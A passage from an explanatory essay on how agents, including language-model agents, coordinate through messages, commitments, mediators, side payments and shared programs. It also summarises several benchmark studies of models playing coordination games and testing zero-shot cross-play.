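A shared clock solves this problem. If the message includes the time it was sent, both robots know one second after that time that it must have arrived, and its arrival becomes common knowledge. Real clocks are never perfectly synchronised, so Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of shared knowledge that are enough for many tasks.

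| What the agents achieve | What the channel must do |
|---|---|
| All learn the fact within a fixed time of each other | Deliver every message, with a known limit on how far arrival times differ |
| All learn the fact eventually | Deliver every message, however late |
| Each knows the fact at a stated time on its own clock | Deliver every message before that time |

These forms relax the timing but still depend on messages arriving. Over a channel that may lose any message, the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will attack eventually. But they can make it very likely if they know that losses are rare.

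*Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, describes a suitable standard called common *p*-belief. Something is common *p*-belief when everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone does, and so on. When *p* is close to 1, this supports roughly the same equilibria as common knowledge. If Lizzi's message arrives and they exchange no confirmations, she and Joanna have common 90% belief that it is a special day and that the message arrived. A long exchange of confirmations gives them more levels of certainty but leaves one of them seriously doubting whether the last message arrived.

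Repeating a message is the simplest way to make it more likely to arrive. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three of three copies is one in a thousand. But copies are often lost together, for instance because the recipient's phone is off, so it helps to spread them over time or use different channels.

Agents can limit the risk even if they know nothing about the pattern of losses. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse a method by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch that uses a fixed number of rounds, *R*. One agent picks a secret number from 1 to *R* at random and includes it in its messages. Each agent keeps a score, which starts at 0 and rises to one more than the lowest score in the messages it receives. At the end, an agent acts if its score is at least the secret number and it knows that everyone is willing.

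The scores never differ by more than one. If Ana finishes ten rounds with 5 and Ben with 4, both act if the number is 4 or less, and neither acts if it is 6 or more. If it is 5, only Ana acts, so the risk is one in ten. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can guarantee a risk below 1/*R* if an adversary who can't see the random choices decides which messages to lose.

### Ana's concession

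Suppose Ana and Ben have a rule to pick plan A. Ana learns that plan B is worth 9 to Ben today, so switching together would raise their total from 5 to 11. She sends Ben a message offering to switch, but 10% of messages are lost. If Ben hears nothing, he follows the rule.

| Ana's plan | Both on B | Both on A | Both insist | Both defer | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no offer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
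| Send one offer and switch | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 9.9 |
| Switch only if Ben confirms | 81% | 10% | 9% | 0% | 9.59 |
| Send three copies and switch | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 10.99 |

Asking for confirmation lowers the total slightly. If the offer is lost, both safely stay on A, but if the confirmation is lost, Ben switches to B while Ana stays on A. Confirmation therefore moves the risk of acting alone from Ana to Ben, which is worth doing when one kind of failure is much worse than the other. If the pair lost 50 when both deferred, instead of getting 0, a single offer without confirmation would average 4.9, while the plan with confirmation would still average 9.59.

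Ana also needs a default that she will still want to follow when no confirmation arrives. With the original payoffs and full concern for Ben, she would expect a total of about 5.2 from switching after silence and 3.6 from staying on A. She would therefore be tempted to switch, which makes the rule "stay on A unless he confirms" unreliable. If both deferring meant a loss of 50, she would want to follow the rule.

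A **deadline** prevents a late offer from changing Ben's mind after Ana has given up. If delivered messages take at most five minutes and Ana's and Ben's clocks differ by at most one minute, an offer that Ana sends at noon can take effect at 12:06 on each person's clock. Ben should ignore it if it arrives later. Both of them know when to stop waiting, but Ana can't tell from the deadline whether the offer arrived.

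Ana's message should also be **safe to repeat**. If she writes "switch plans" and Ben receives two copies, he may switch to B and back to A. "Choose B at today's meeting" has the same effect however many copies he receives, and naming the meeting stops an old copy from affecting a later meeting.

The safest rule is one under which **acting alone does little harm**. On a normal day, both plans yield 5, so Ana and Ben can choose which one silence will mean. If silence means A, a lost message saying "B" leaves both deferring, for a total of 0. If silence means B, a lost message saying "A" leaves both insisting, for a total of 2. Silence should therefore mean B, the plan that Ben, the receiver, prefers. Ana can then concede without sending anything, because Ben will already be on B. This works only if Ben doesn't also concede on his own initiative, so the rule should let only one of them concede.

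## Commitments, contracts and mediators

Unlike a message, a visible commitment gives Ben no reason to doubt what Ana will do. If Ana binds herself to plan A, for instance with a deposit, he joins her and their payoffs total 5. Binding herself to B would produce the same total, but Ben would get the 3. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other chooses after seeing the commitment. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that the second player in such a game always sees the commitment, which a designer has to ensure in practice.

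Ana's concern for Ben can also weaken her commitment to A. Suppose Ben goes to B anyway, hoping that she will follow. If she is self-interested, she gains 1 by joining him, so any penalty above 1 for leaving A will keep her there. If she values his payoff as much as her own, joining him raises the total from 2 to 5, so the penalty has to be above 3. Kind agents therefore need larger penalties to keep their commitments, and a partner who knows this may ignore a commitment he expects them to break.

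Agents can use software to make commitments that nobody can withdraw. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies self-executing programs that an agent cannot alter after choosing them. Smart contracts, which are agreements written as code that a shared network runs automatically, can work this way.

### When both agents can commit

If Ana and Ben must commit at the same moment, choosing a commitment is the same as choosing an action, so they face the original table again. They do better if each may also wait. An agent who waits sees any commitment the other has made and matches it. If both wait, they choose as they would have without the commitment device.

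| | Commits to own favourite | Commits to the other's | Waits | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 9/16 | 1/16 | 6/16 | 3.75 |
| Full concern | 5/16 | 3/16 | 8/16 | 4.06 |

These are the equilibria in which Ana and Ben behave alike. The totals are the same as after one round of simultaneous announcements, but the failures last longer because agents who have bound themselves cannot try again after a clash. If both commit to being stubborn for ten meetings, the pair earns 20 out of a possible 50, and if both commit to being generous, they earn nothing. Both can see the mistake at the first meeting, but they must repeat it at the other nine.

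The simplest remedy is a shared register that accepts only the first commitment it receives. The second agent finds the register closed, reads the entry and joins that plan. Another remedy is to make commitments conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that one player's unconditional promise does not lead to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but that mutual cooperation can be stable if each player promises to cooperate if the other does. It also warns that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Ana and Ben could each add the clause "if we have both conceded, we both take A." This works only if both commitments contain the same clause. If Ben's says "we both take B" instead, they will swap plans again.

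### A mediator who tosses a coin

A mediator is a third party that tells each agent what to do in order to coordinate their choices. Suppose a mediator tosses a fair coin and tells both Ana and Ben "A" on heads and "B" on tails. Each can check whether they would do better by disobeying if the other obeys.

| Advice to both | Ana obeys | Ana disobeys | Ben obeys | Ben disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
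| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Neither gains by disobeying, so they always match, and each averages 2.5. This is a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) describes a mediator who draws a combination of actions at random, using known probabilities, and privately tells each player only their own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying the mediator when the others obey.

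Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the mediator recommends *x* to one player and *y* to the other, and let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's payoff. For every recommendation *x* and every alternative *x*′, the sum over *y* of *p*(*x*, *y*)[*u*(*x*′, *y*) − *u*(*x*, *y*)] must be zero or less, and the same must hold for the other player. When the advice is A, the sum is ½(0 − 3) = −1.5 for Ana and ½(1 − 2) = −0.5 for Ben.

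No one has to enforce this advice, but each agent has to trust that the other received the same advice and will follow it. Ben's obedience is not evidence that the coin is fair, because he would still do best by obeying, and would get 2 every time, if the mediator always named A.

Ana and Ben can create their own shared coin flip if they can exchange one message at the same time. Each sends 0 or 1 at random. If the numbers are equal they take A, and otherwise they take B. As long as one of them chooses with even odds, the other cannot bias the result. They get the full 5 after a single round because their messages create a shared signal instead of announcing competing plans. They must already have agreed what equal numbers mean, and neither may see the other's number before sending.

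Their coin can be public, but some mediators must advise each agent privately. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose both get 6 if they swerve, a driver who goes straight alone gets 7 while the other gets 2, and both get 0 if they crash. Half the time, a mediator tells both to swerve. The other half, it tells one to go straight and the other to swerve, choosing each driver equally often to go straight. A driver told to swerve knows the other was told the same with probability 2/3. Swerving and going straight then both average 14/3, so the driver has no reason to disobey. If drivers could see each other's advice, one who saw that both had been told to swerve would go straight to get 7 instead of 6.

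*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calculates that advice like this yields an average total of 10.5 in its game. The best Nash equilibrium of that game averages about 9.3. Larger groups may not need an outsider even for private advice. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) proves that in any finite game with at least five players who all know the payoffs, the players can reproduce any correlated equilibrium through encrypted cheap talk.

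### Payments and penalties

A side payment is a transfer that one player promises to make to another if a particular outcome occurs. Suppose Ana makes a binding promise to pay Ben 4 if he picks A and she picks B. Ben then does better by picking A, whatever she picks, because he gets 2 instead of 1 if she picks A, and 4 instead of 3 if she picks B. Ana picks A as well, so she doesn't have to pay.

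If Ben makes the mirror-image promise at the same time, he owes Ana 4 if she picks B and he picks A. Ana's promise applies to the same outcome, in which both defer, so the two promises cancel and the game is unchanged.

Transfers also don't change the incentives of agents who value each other's payoffs as much as their own. Moving 4 from Ana to Ben leaves their total unchanged, so neither has a new reason to choose differently. A penalty that destroys money or pays it to a stranger still works, because it lowers their total.

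Binding offers can even make a good outcome unreachable. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie with a lopsided game of Chicken. The total payoff is highest, at 3, when the first driver swerves and gets 1 while the second goes straight and gets 2. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if this happens. The promise works as a threat, because the first driver would now lose 19 by swerving when the second goes straight, but only 10 in a crash. The first driver will therefore go straight whatever the second does, so the second has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, the total drops to 2, and the 20 is never paid.

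Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to limit the size of each promise. Players pledge small amounts over several rounds, and bargaining continues only while everyone agrees. In one example, both players get 0 if they match on A. If they match on B, the first gets 10 and the second loses 3, and if they mismatch, each loses 2. The first player pledges 1 in each of six rounds, after which B would give the first player 4 and the second 3. If anyone breaks the pattern, bargaining stops and both play A. No single pledge is large enough to make A unstable, so nobody gains by breaking the pattern.

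The proof covers almost any finite game, but it shows only that players *can* reach a good deal this way. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that when several deals would improve on the original outcome, choosing one is again a battle of the sexes. They suggest a default, such as splitting the gain equally.

Payments have to depend on what the other player does. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that when players of a one-shot game can give each other some of their reward, nobody gives anything in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, and the option to give adds no new equilibria of that kind. Gifts did help learning agents in a stag hunt, where early gifts reduced the loss from hunting stag alone while the agents were still learning.

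### Delegates, and programs that read each other

A mediator with more power can choose on the agents' behalf. If Ana and Ben both hand their decision to the same delegate, the delegate picks one plan for both. But if each appoints a different delegate, the two delegates face the same coordination problem that Ana and Ben did.

Agents can also delegate to programs that read each other's code before acting. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one. The best-known example, by Preston McAfee, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Ana and Ben could both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to me, follow today's shared coin. Otherwise, pick my own player's favourite." Each would average 2.5. If Ana switched to a program that always picks A, Ben's program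 would detect the mismatch and pick B, and Ana would get only 1.

The test for identical code is fragile. If Ben's copy contains one extra space, both programs insist. Programs that analyze each other's behavior instead may never finish. This happens if each is written to match the other's action and runs the other to find out what that action is.

Even working programs can fail to coordinate when the people who submit them guess wrongly about each other. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) imagine two people whose AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first person prefers slot 1, the second prefers slot 2, and both would rather meet in slot 3 than not meet. If each expects the other's program to demand its user's preferred slot but give in to a program that never yields, both submit programs that never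 yield, and no meeting takes place.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a renegotiation step. Each program first works out what the two original programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as slot 3, they take it. Otherwise they do what the original programs would have done. Under some assumptions about the players' beliefs, including that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate, each player does at least as well by accepting any improvement up to a guaranteed minimum. That minimum is the least the player would get from any outcome that cannot be improved for both. It is 2 for both Ana and Ben, so the shared coin would meet it for each of them. The programs still clash if Ana's proposes A as the improvement and Ben's proposes B.

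Language models can already read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would always cooperate with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that involve chance, which is a problem for agents that want to randomize their choices.

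### What each device relies on

Advice from a mediator needs only a signal that both agents receive. The other devices need something that holds agents to their word.

| Device | What it needs | Whom the agents must trust | How it can still end in a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment by one agent | Enforcement, and a way for the other to see it | Whoever enforces it | The other agent misses it or commits at the same time |
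| Mediator's advice | A shared signal | The mediator, to send matching advice and toss fairly | One agent misses or misreads the advice, or they consult different mediators |
| Payments and penalties | Enforcement | Whoever holds the money and judges what happened | Both make offers at once and the offers cancel |
| Delegation | Control over both choices | The delegate | Each agent appoints a different delegate |
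| Programs that read each other | A guarantee that the published code is what runs | Whoever runs the programs | The programs fail to recognise each other, or both insist |

Agents that combine devices still need to read signals correctly. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) considers two cars at a junction that inspect each other's programs and act on a common signal. A car that had learned to misread the signal in its own favour would do better than an honest one. Inspecting its program would catch this only if the misreading were visible in the code. The paper also suggests that each car commit to a penalty for ignoring the signal that is larger than what it could gain by doing so.

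### GT-HarmBench

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 language models handle such games in realistic, high-stakes scenarios. They had GPT-5.1 turn suitable AI risks from a catalogue compiled at MIT into 1,535 scenarios, such as two hospitals choosing a data standard or two ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario follows one of six games. As a check, two people independently sorted 30 of the scenarios by game and agreed on 26.

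Each model advised both sides separately, without access to the advice it had given the other. The researchers then counted how often the two answers produced the highest total payoff.

| Game | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination, with no conflict over where to match | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% |
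| One option best for everyone | 28 | 100% |
| All | 1,535 | 61% |

In the battle of the sexes, the models matched slightly less often than the 50% expected from random choice, with results ranging from 23% for GPT-5 Nano to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5. Identical agents with nothing to tell them apart can match at most 50% of the time, so scores above that suggest that the stories contained clues. Without the stories, Claude Opus 4.5 fell to about 11%. The small Llama 3.2 3B rose from 37% to about 94%, but it never reached the best outcome in the games where one option is best for everyone. It was probably choosing the same label every time, which is enough to produce a match.

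Cobben and colleagues then tried five devices on six of the models, each in four wordings. They only described the devices, in a few sentences added to each story. No promise was binding, no money was transferred, and no mediator drew a recommendation at random.

| Device | What the text told each side |
|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it intends to take the recommended action |
| Contract | The other side has legally bound itself to take it |
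| Mediator | A respected mediator privately recommends that you take it |
| Penalties | Both sides have signed a contract, and you will pay if you don't take it |
| Payments | The other side will pay you for taking it |

All five raised the share of best outcomes above the baseline of 0.62, with gains ranging from 0.03 for contracts to 0.31 for the mediator. The average gain also varied by model, from 0.04 for GPT-5 Mini to 0.31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

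In Chicken, however, crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. This happened because of the wording. Each side read that the *other* would swerve, and the best reply to that is to go straight, so both did. A real contract binding both drivers to swerve would have made a crash impossible. The experiment instead reproduces a different danger, in which each agent wrongly believes that the other has already conceded and takes advantage of it.

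The mediator's success shows that models tend to follow compatible advice, but not that they could agree on a mediator or would obey one when doing so meant a real loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player would ignore advice to cooperate, so the models that cooperated were following a respected adviser rather than an incentive. The researchers also filled in every recommendation from a single target outcome, so in the battle of the sexes they had already decided where the two sides should meet.

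### CoopEval

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built contracts and mediators into the rules of the game, so that a contract changed the players' points and a mediator chose moves for the players who delegated to it. Six language models, each told to maximise its own points, played every combination of opponents in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues scaled the average payoff so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

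| Device | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Contracts ranked last among the devices in GT-HarmBench and first in CoopEval, but they worked differently in each. In GT-HarmBench, each side read that the other was bound. In CoopEval, players proposed payments, voted on the proposals, and played under the winning contract only if everyone accepted it. Mediation scored lower than contracts in CoopEval partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often declined to delegate to the mediator. When the researchers simulated a population in which stronger models gradually replaced weaker ones, contracts and mediation both reached a score of about 1.

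Unlike in Ana and Ben's problem, the obstacle in these dilemmas is temptation, and everyone can see which outcome a good contract should protect. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, where the obstacle is a lack of confidence in the other players. Every device except contracts solved it for every model. Contracts failed with GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and the researchers suspect that they may be too complicated for weaker models to reason about.

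Ana and Ben would have trouble at the proposal stage, because she could propose a contract for A and he one for B. CoopEval's voting rule happens to deal with this. Each player may approve any number of proposals, and the system breaks ties at random. If Ana and Ben each approve only their own, the tie-break selects one of the two with equal probability, as the mediator's coin would. Both then do best by accepting the winning contract, which needs no penalties because matching is already in their interest.

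## Testing whether a group of agents will coordinate

Two agents can match every time in a test and still fail in use, because the test may have given them a cue or a familiar partner that they won't have later. To find out what they depend on, a tester can change one feature of the set-up at a time. For a pair like Ana and Ben, the procedure is:

1. **Fix the channel and the roles.** Write down everything each agent sees before it chooses, including messages, earlier moves, its own name or number, and what it knows about its partner.
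2. **Rotate the labels.** Change the names and order of the options. Separately, swap the agents' own names and seats.
3. **Run self-play and cross-play.** Self-play tests an agent with copies of itself, and cross-play tests it with independently made partners. Each pair should play in both seatings.
4. **Compare the results with simple benchmarks.** If Ana and Ben each toss a fair coin, they match 50% of the time. In the self-interested equilibrium they match 37.5% of the time. Both give an average total of 3, whereas a rule that both know gives 5.
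5. **Count mutual deference and mutual insistence separately**, for each seating.

With 100 independent trials, a true match rate of 50% can easily produce an observed rate anywhere from 40% to 60%. If the agents are fixed programs that always make the same choice in the same situation, replaying one pair adds no information, so the tester needs more independently written programs.

### What one mismatch rate can hide

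Suppose two pairs of agents each play Ana and Ben's game 100 times, and both pairs fail to match 58 times. The counts below are invented, using the values expected if each member of the stubborn pair insists 70% of the time and each member of the accommodating pair insists 30% of the time. The tester then advises all four agents to give way a little more, which lowers each agent's chance of insisting by ten percentage points.

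| | Match | Both insist | Both defer | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn pair | 42 | 49 | 9 | 3.08 |
| Stubborn pair after the advice | 48 | 36 | 16 | 3.12 |
| Accommodating pair | 42 | 9 | 49 | 2.28 |
| Accommodating pair after the advice | 32 | 4 | 64 | 1.68 |

The advice helps the stubborn pair slightly but seriously harms the accommodating pair, which needs the opposite advice. If each accommodating agent insisted 40% of the time instead of 30%, the pair would match 48 times and average 2.72. Both pairs mismatch 58% of the time, so the mismatch rate can't be used to tell which advice a pair needs. DPBench's deadlock rate had the same weakness.

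### Copies of the same model

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran self-play with 13 language models. Two of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their makers' servers, and the other 11 are small downloadable models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Two copies of a model played each game once, without messages, choosing among two to ten actions. The researchers told each copy that its counterpart was the same model and asked it to maximise its own reward, so these were not agents who cared about each other. They also rotated the action labels so that a model that habitually picked the first option would not appear to coordinate.

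The score compares a pair's average total, *a*, with three benchmarks. *N* is the lowest total in any equilibrium where both players behave alike, *O* is the best total in the payoff table, and *W* is the worst.

- If *a* is at least *N*, the score is (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*).
- If *a* is below *N*, the score is (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*).

A score of 1 therefore means the best possible outcome, 0 means equilibrium play and −1 means the worst outcome. For Ana and Ben, *N* is 3, *O* is 5 and *W* is 0, so a pair who always insisted would score −1/3 and a pair who always deferred would score −1. In a standard battle of the sexes, where every mismatch has a payoff of 0, both pairs would score −1. The score helps compare different games, but it does not replace the separate counts.

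The two hosted models did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 1.00 across game sizes in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds, including Chicken and anti-coordination, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, including the battle of the sexes.

Several small models scored above 0 when they had to match but below −0.5 when they had to differ. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes. In the paper's example of that game, where the payoffs for a match are 3 and 2, that score would mean the agents matched about 6% of the time. Among the 11 models, larger ones were not consistently better. The researchers also ran games between teams of two or three agents, but left out the hosted models because of the cost. Most models did worse than equilibrium play once those games had three actions.

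### Was the player number a tie-breaker?

GPT-5.6 Luna's high score in anti-coordination is surprising, because identical agents cannot reliably choose different actions. One possible explanation is that the copies knew their player numbers. Sinishaw and colleagues describe querying the two copies "as Players 1 and 2", but they attribute the small models' failures to the lack of a "player index to break the tie". They do not print the prompts, so readers cannot tell whether the copies were given their numbers.

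Suppose there are two actions, and the players get the same reward whichever way they differ. Copies with identical instructions differ at most half the time, and they differ that often in equilibrium, so they can score no higher than 0. A score of 0.86 would require them to differ 93% of the time. Adding actions raises the limit and the equilibrium total together, so their highest possible score remains 0.

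Something therefore probably distinguished the two copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and a rule as simple as "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 takes the second" would have been enough for them to coordinate. If the small models had the same player numbers, they failed to use them. Similarly, the names Leader and Follower did not help agents until the Theory of Scene prompt explained how to divide the work.

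Agents may coordinate by using their player numbers, and rotating the action labels does not control for this because the players keep their numbers. A tester can run the game once with numbered players and once with identical prompts. If the agents succeed only with the numbers, they were relying on them. That is fine as long as the agents will also have numbers in deployment and all follow the same rule about what the numbers mean.

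### Partners made independently

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used nine small games to test whether agents can coordinate with an independently made partner they have never met. They tested text agents, where a language model chooses each move during play, and code agents, where the model writes a program for both seats in a single attempt before the game starts. They instructed the models to aim for a good score with independently made partners.

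In the game Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. Alice has these options:

- end the game for a joint reward of 1;
- remove the wall, which costs 5 and lets Bob see the animal;
- turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off, for free.

Bob can then guess or decline to guess. The pair gain 10 if he guesses right and lose 10 if he guesses wrong, while declining gives a reward of 0.5.

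If Alice and Bob both take "light on" to mean cat, they get 10 every time, and the opposite code works just as well. If they use different codes, they lose 10. Let *p* be the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intended. If he guesses, signalling is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average, while removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Signalling is better only if *p* is above 3/4. If nothing favours either code, *p* is 1/2, and Alice should remove the wall.

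As a text agent, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time. It nearly always turned on the light instead, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two copies could share a code if the model consistently preferred one, but knowing that a partner is a copy is useful only if both copies reason their way to the same code and that code carries information.

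Newer models were not reliably more careful. Without being told anything about a copy, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall 6 to 11% of the time, depending on how long the researchers let it reason. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 0% with little reasoning to 74% with a lot, and Grok 4.5's rose from 26% to 49%.

The code agents' results show why self-play is not enough. The table gives their average scores in Cat and Dog.

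| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another run of the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Average of all five models tested | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

All three models look almost perfect if they are tested only in self-play. Claude's programs failed when paired with programs from another run of Claude. Gemini's programs worked across runs because every run used a compatible code, but they failed with programs by other models. Removing the wall would have scored 5 in every column.

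### Both wait, or both go

The narrow tunnel is closer to Ana and Ben's problem. Two agents start at opposite ends and must swap places, but only one fits in the middle, so one has to wait. Each turn deducts 1 point. Hayler and colleagues based the game on a 2024 video of two Waymo driverless cars that each hesitated to let the other through.

Text agents rarely got stuck in self-play. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in none of its 50 trials, and GPT-5.2 failed in 2%. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored −5 with themselves but −68.3 with programs from other runs of Claude. For the second test, the researchers divided six programs into three pairs, and two of the pairs got stuck. This 67% failure rate shows that the problem exists but is a poor estimate of how common it is.

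Two of the published programs follow opposite rules. The agent travelling right waits in one by Claude but goes first in one by GPT-5.2. If Claude's program travels right, both wait. If they swap ends, both try to enter at once and block each other. Bolder programs would help in the first case and more patient ones in the second, but the two programs need to follow the same rule. A tester who averaged the results from both arrangements would see a mix of waiting and entering, and might wrongly conclude that the agents were choosing at random.

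Self-play can also make an agent look worse than it is. In another of the nine games, two players try to pull the same lever in each of ten rounds, choosing from five levers that each player sees numbered in a different order. One program by Claude starts with its own lever 1 and moves to its partner's lever only if that lever has a higher number. Unless two copies start on the same lever, each sees the other on a higher number, so both move and they swap levers. Each then sees the other on lever 1, a lower number, so both stay where they are for the rest of the game. Claude's programs averaged 2.3 out of 10 when paired with themselves but 9.2 when paired with programs from other runs, because a partner that follows a different rule can stay put while Claude's program moves.

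### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short instruction, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and give it to all their agents. The instruction contains general principles, not the solution to any particular game. Their handwritten version tells agents to avoid actions that rely on a code or division of roles which could just as well be reversed. They also had a language model evolve a shorter version through repeated trials. This version recommends choosing actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have over ones that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason.

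In Cat and Dog, text agents built on different models all chose to remove the wall when given the handwritten definition, and scored 5 every time. The definition also raised the average score of programs written by different models from −0.5 to 4.5. Giving text agents worked examples of good coordination in other games was much less reliable.

Elsewhere the definition had costs. The table shows Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent in self-play.

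| Game | Score without | Score with | Failures without | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.8 | 5.0 | 53% | 0% |
| Ten-round signalling game | 95.8 | 50.0 | 4% | 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | 14% | 30% |
| Narrow tunnel | −5.6 | −5.9 | 0% | 0% |

In the ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players can learn from earlier rounds. Without the definition, Grok's agents usually settled on a code and earned close to the maximum of 100. With it, they paid for the safe option in every round and never tried to form a code.

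In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses, with a penalty of 1,000 points, if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. With the definition, the agents failed twice as often, but their average score improved enormously because they stopped collapsing the bridge and began waiting for each other to step onto it. The definition replaced mutual insistence with mutual deference, which loses far fewer points in this game. The same shift would do harm in the case of Ana and Ben, where mutual deference is the worse failure.

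The handwritten version, like the prompt to reject arbitrary conventions in the Theory of Scene tests, gives agents no rule for who goes first. It suits tasks with a safe option that doesn't depend on the partner. But when agents must take different roles, developers also need to agree on how to assign those roles.

### Agents that test and revise their programs

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the first study, reported a far more favourable result. Newer models had up to two hours to write a program, run it against itself and improve it. The models were instructed to write a program that would do well with independently made partners, which they never saw. Each run used differently worded instructions, so matching programs could not depend on identical prompts.

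The researchers used three established tests. In Overcooked V2, two cooks prepare soups, and in many kitchens only one of them can see the recipe. In Yokai, two players group face-down cards by colour. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints. Each cell in the table gives a program's average score with itself, followed by its score with programs from other runs of the same method (cross-play). The earlier method is the one with the best cross-play score.

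| Task | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked: one cook demonstrates the recipe | 162 / 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Overcooked: the cooks must form a code during play | 95 / 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Yokai: nine cards, perfect memory | 6.6 / 4.8 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 |
| Hanabi | 24.5 / 24.4 | 19.7 / 19.4 | 20.6 / 19.5 |

In Overcooked and Yokai, the programs scored only slightly lower when paired with an unfamiliar partner. Programs by different models also worked well together, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best mixed pair. But some gaps remained. In the Overcooked kitchen where cooks must form a code, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 when paired with themselves but only 120 with programs from its other runs.

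Results from Hanabi also show why the choice of test partners matters. The best earlier method, which trains neural networks through self-play while encouraging varied moves, did almost perfectly in cross-play between its own runs. But it scored only 4.4 with a bot that follows the conventions of experienced human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with that bot, and 20.3 when the researchers supplied a written description of the conventions, close to the 21.1 the bot scores with itself. Success in cross-play between runs of one method is therefore only a minimum requirement, and a shared written convention can make up much of the shortfall with other partners.

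### Why the two studies disagree

The better results could each be explained by newer models, the chance to revise, or easier tasks. Chirra and colleagues tested the first two explanations by also asking models to write a program in a single attempt. These are the cross-play scores in one Overcooked kitchen, where the best earlier method scored 112.

| Model | Single attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
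| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 151 | 191 |

Both the model and the revision made a large difference. Revised programs beat single attempts in 25 of 30 comparisons across ten tasks and three models. GPT-6 Astra's single attempts already beat the strongest earlier method on nine of the ten tasks.

The models might also have remembered solutions from their training, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation for their scores. In two new kitchens, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for an ordinary self-play method. GPT-6 Astra also could not name any of the six standard Overcooked kitchens, though the Claude models could name them all.

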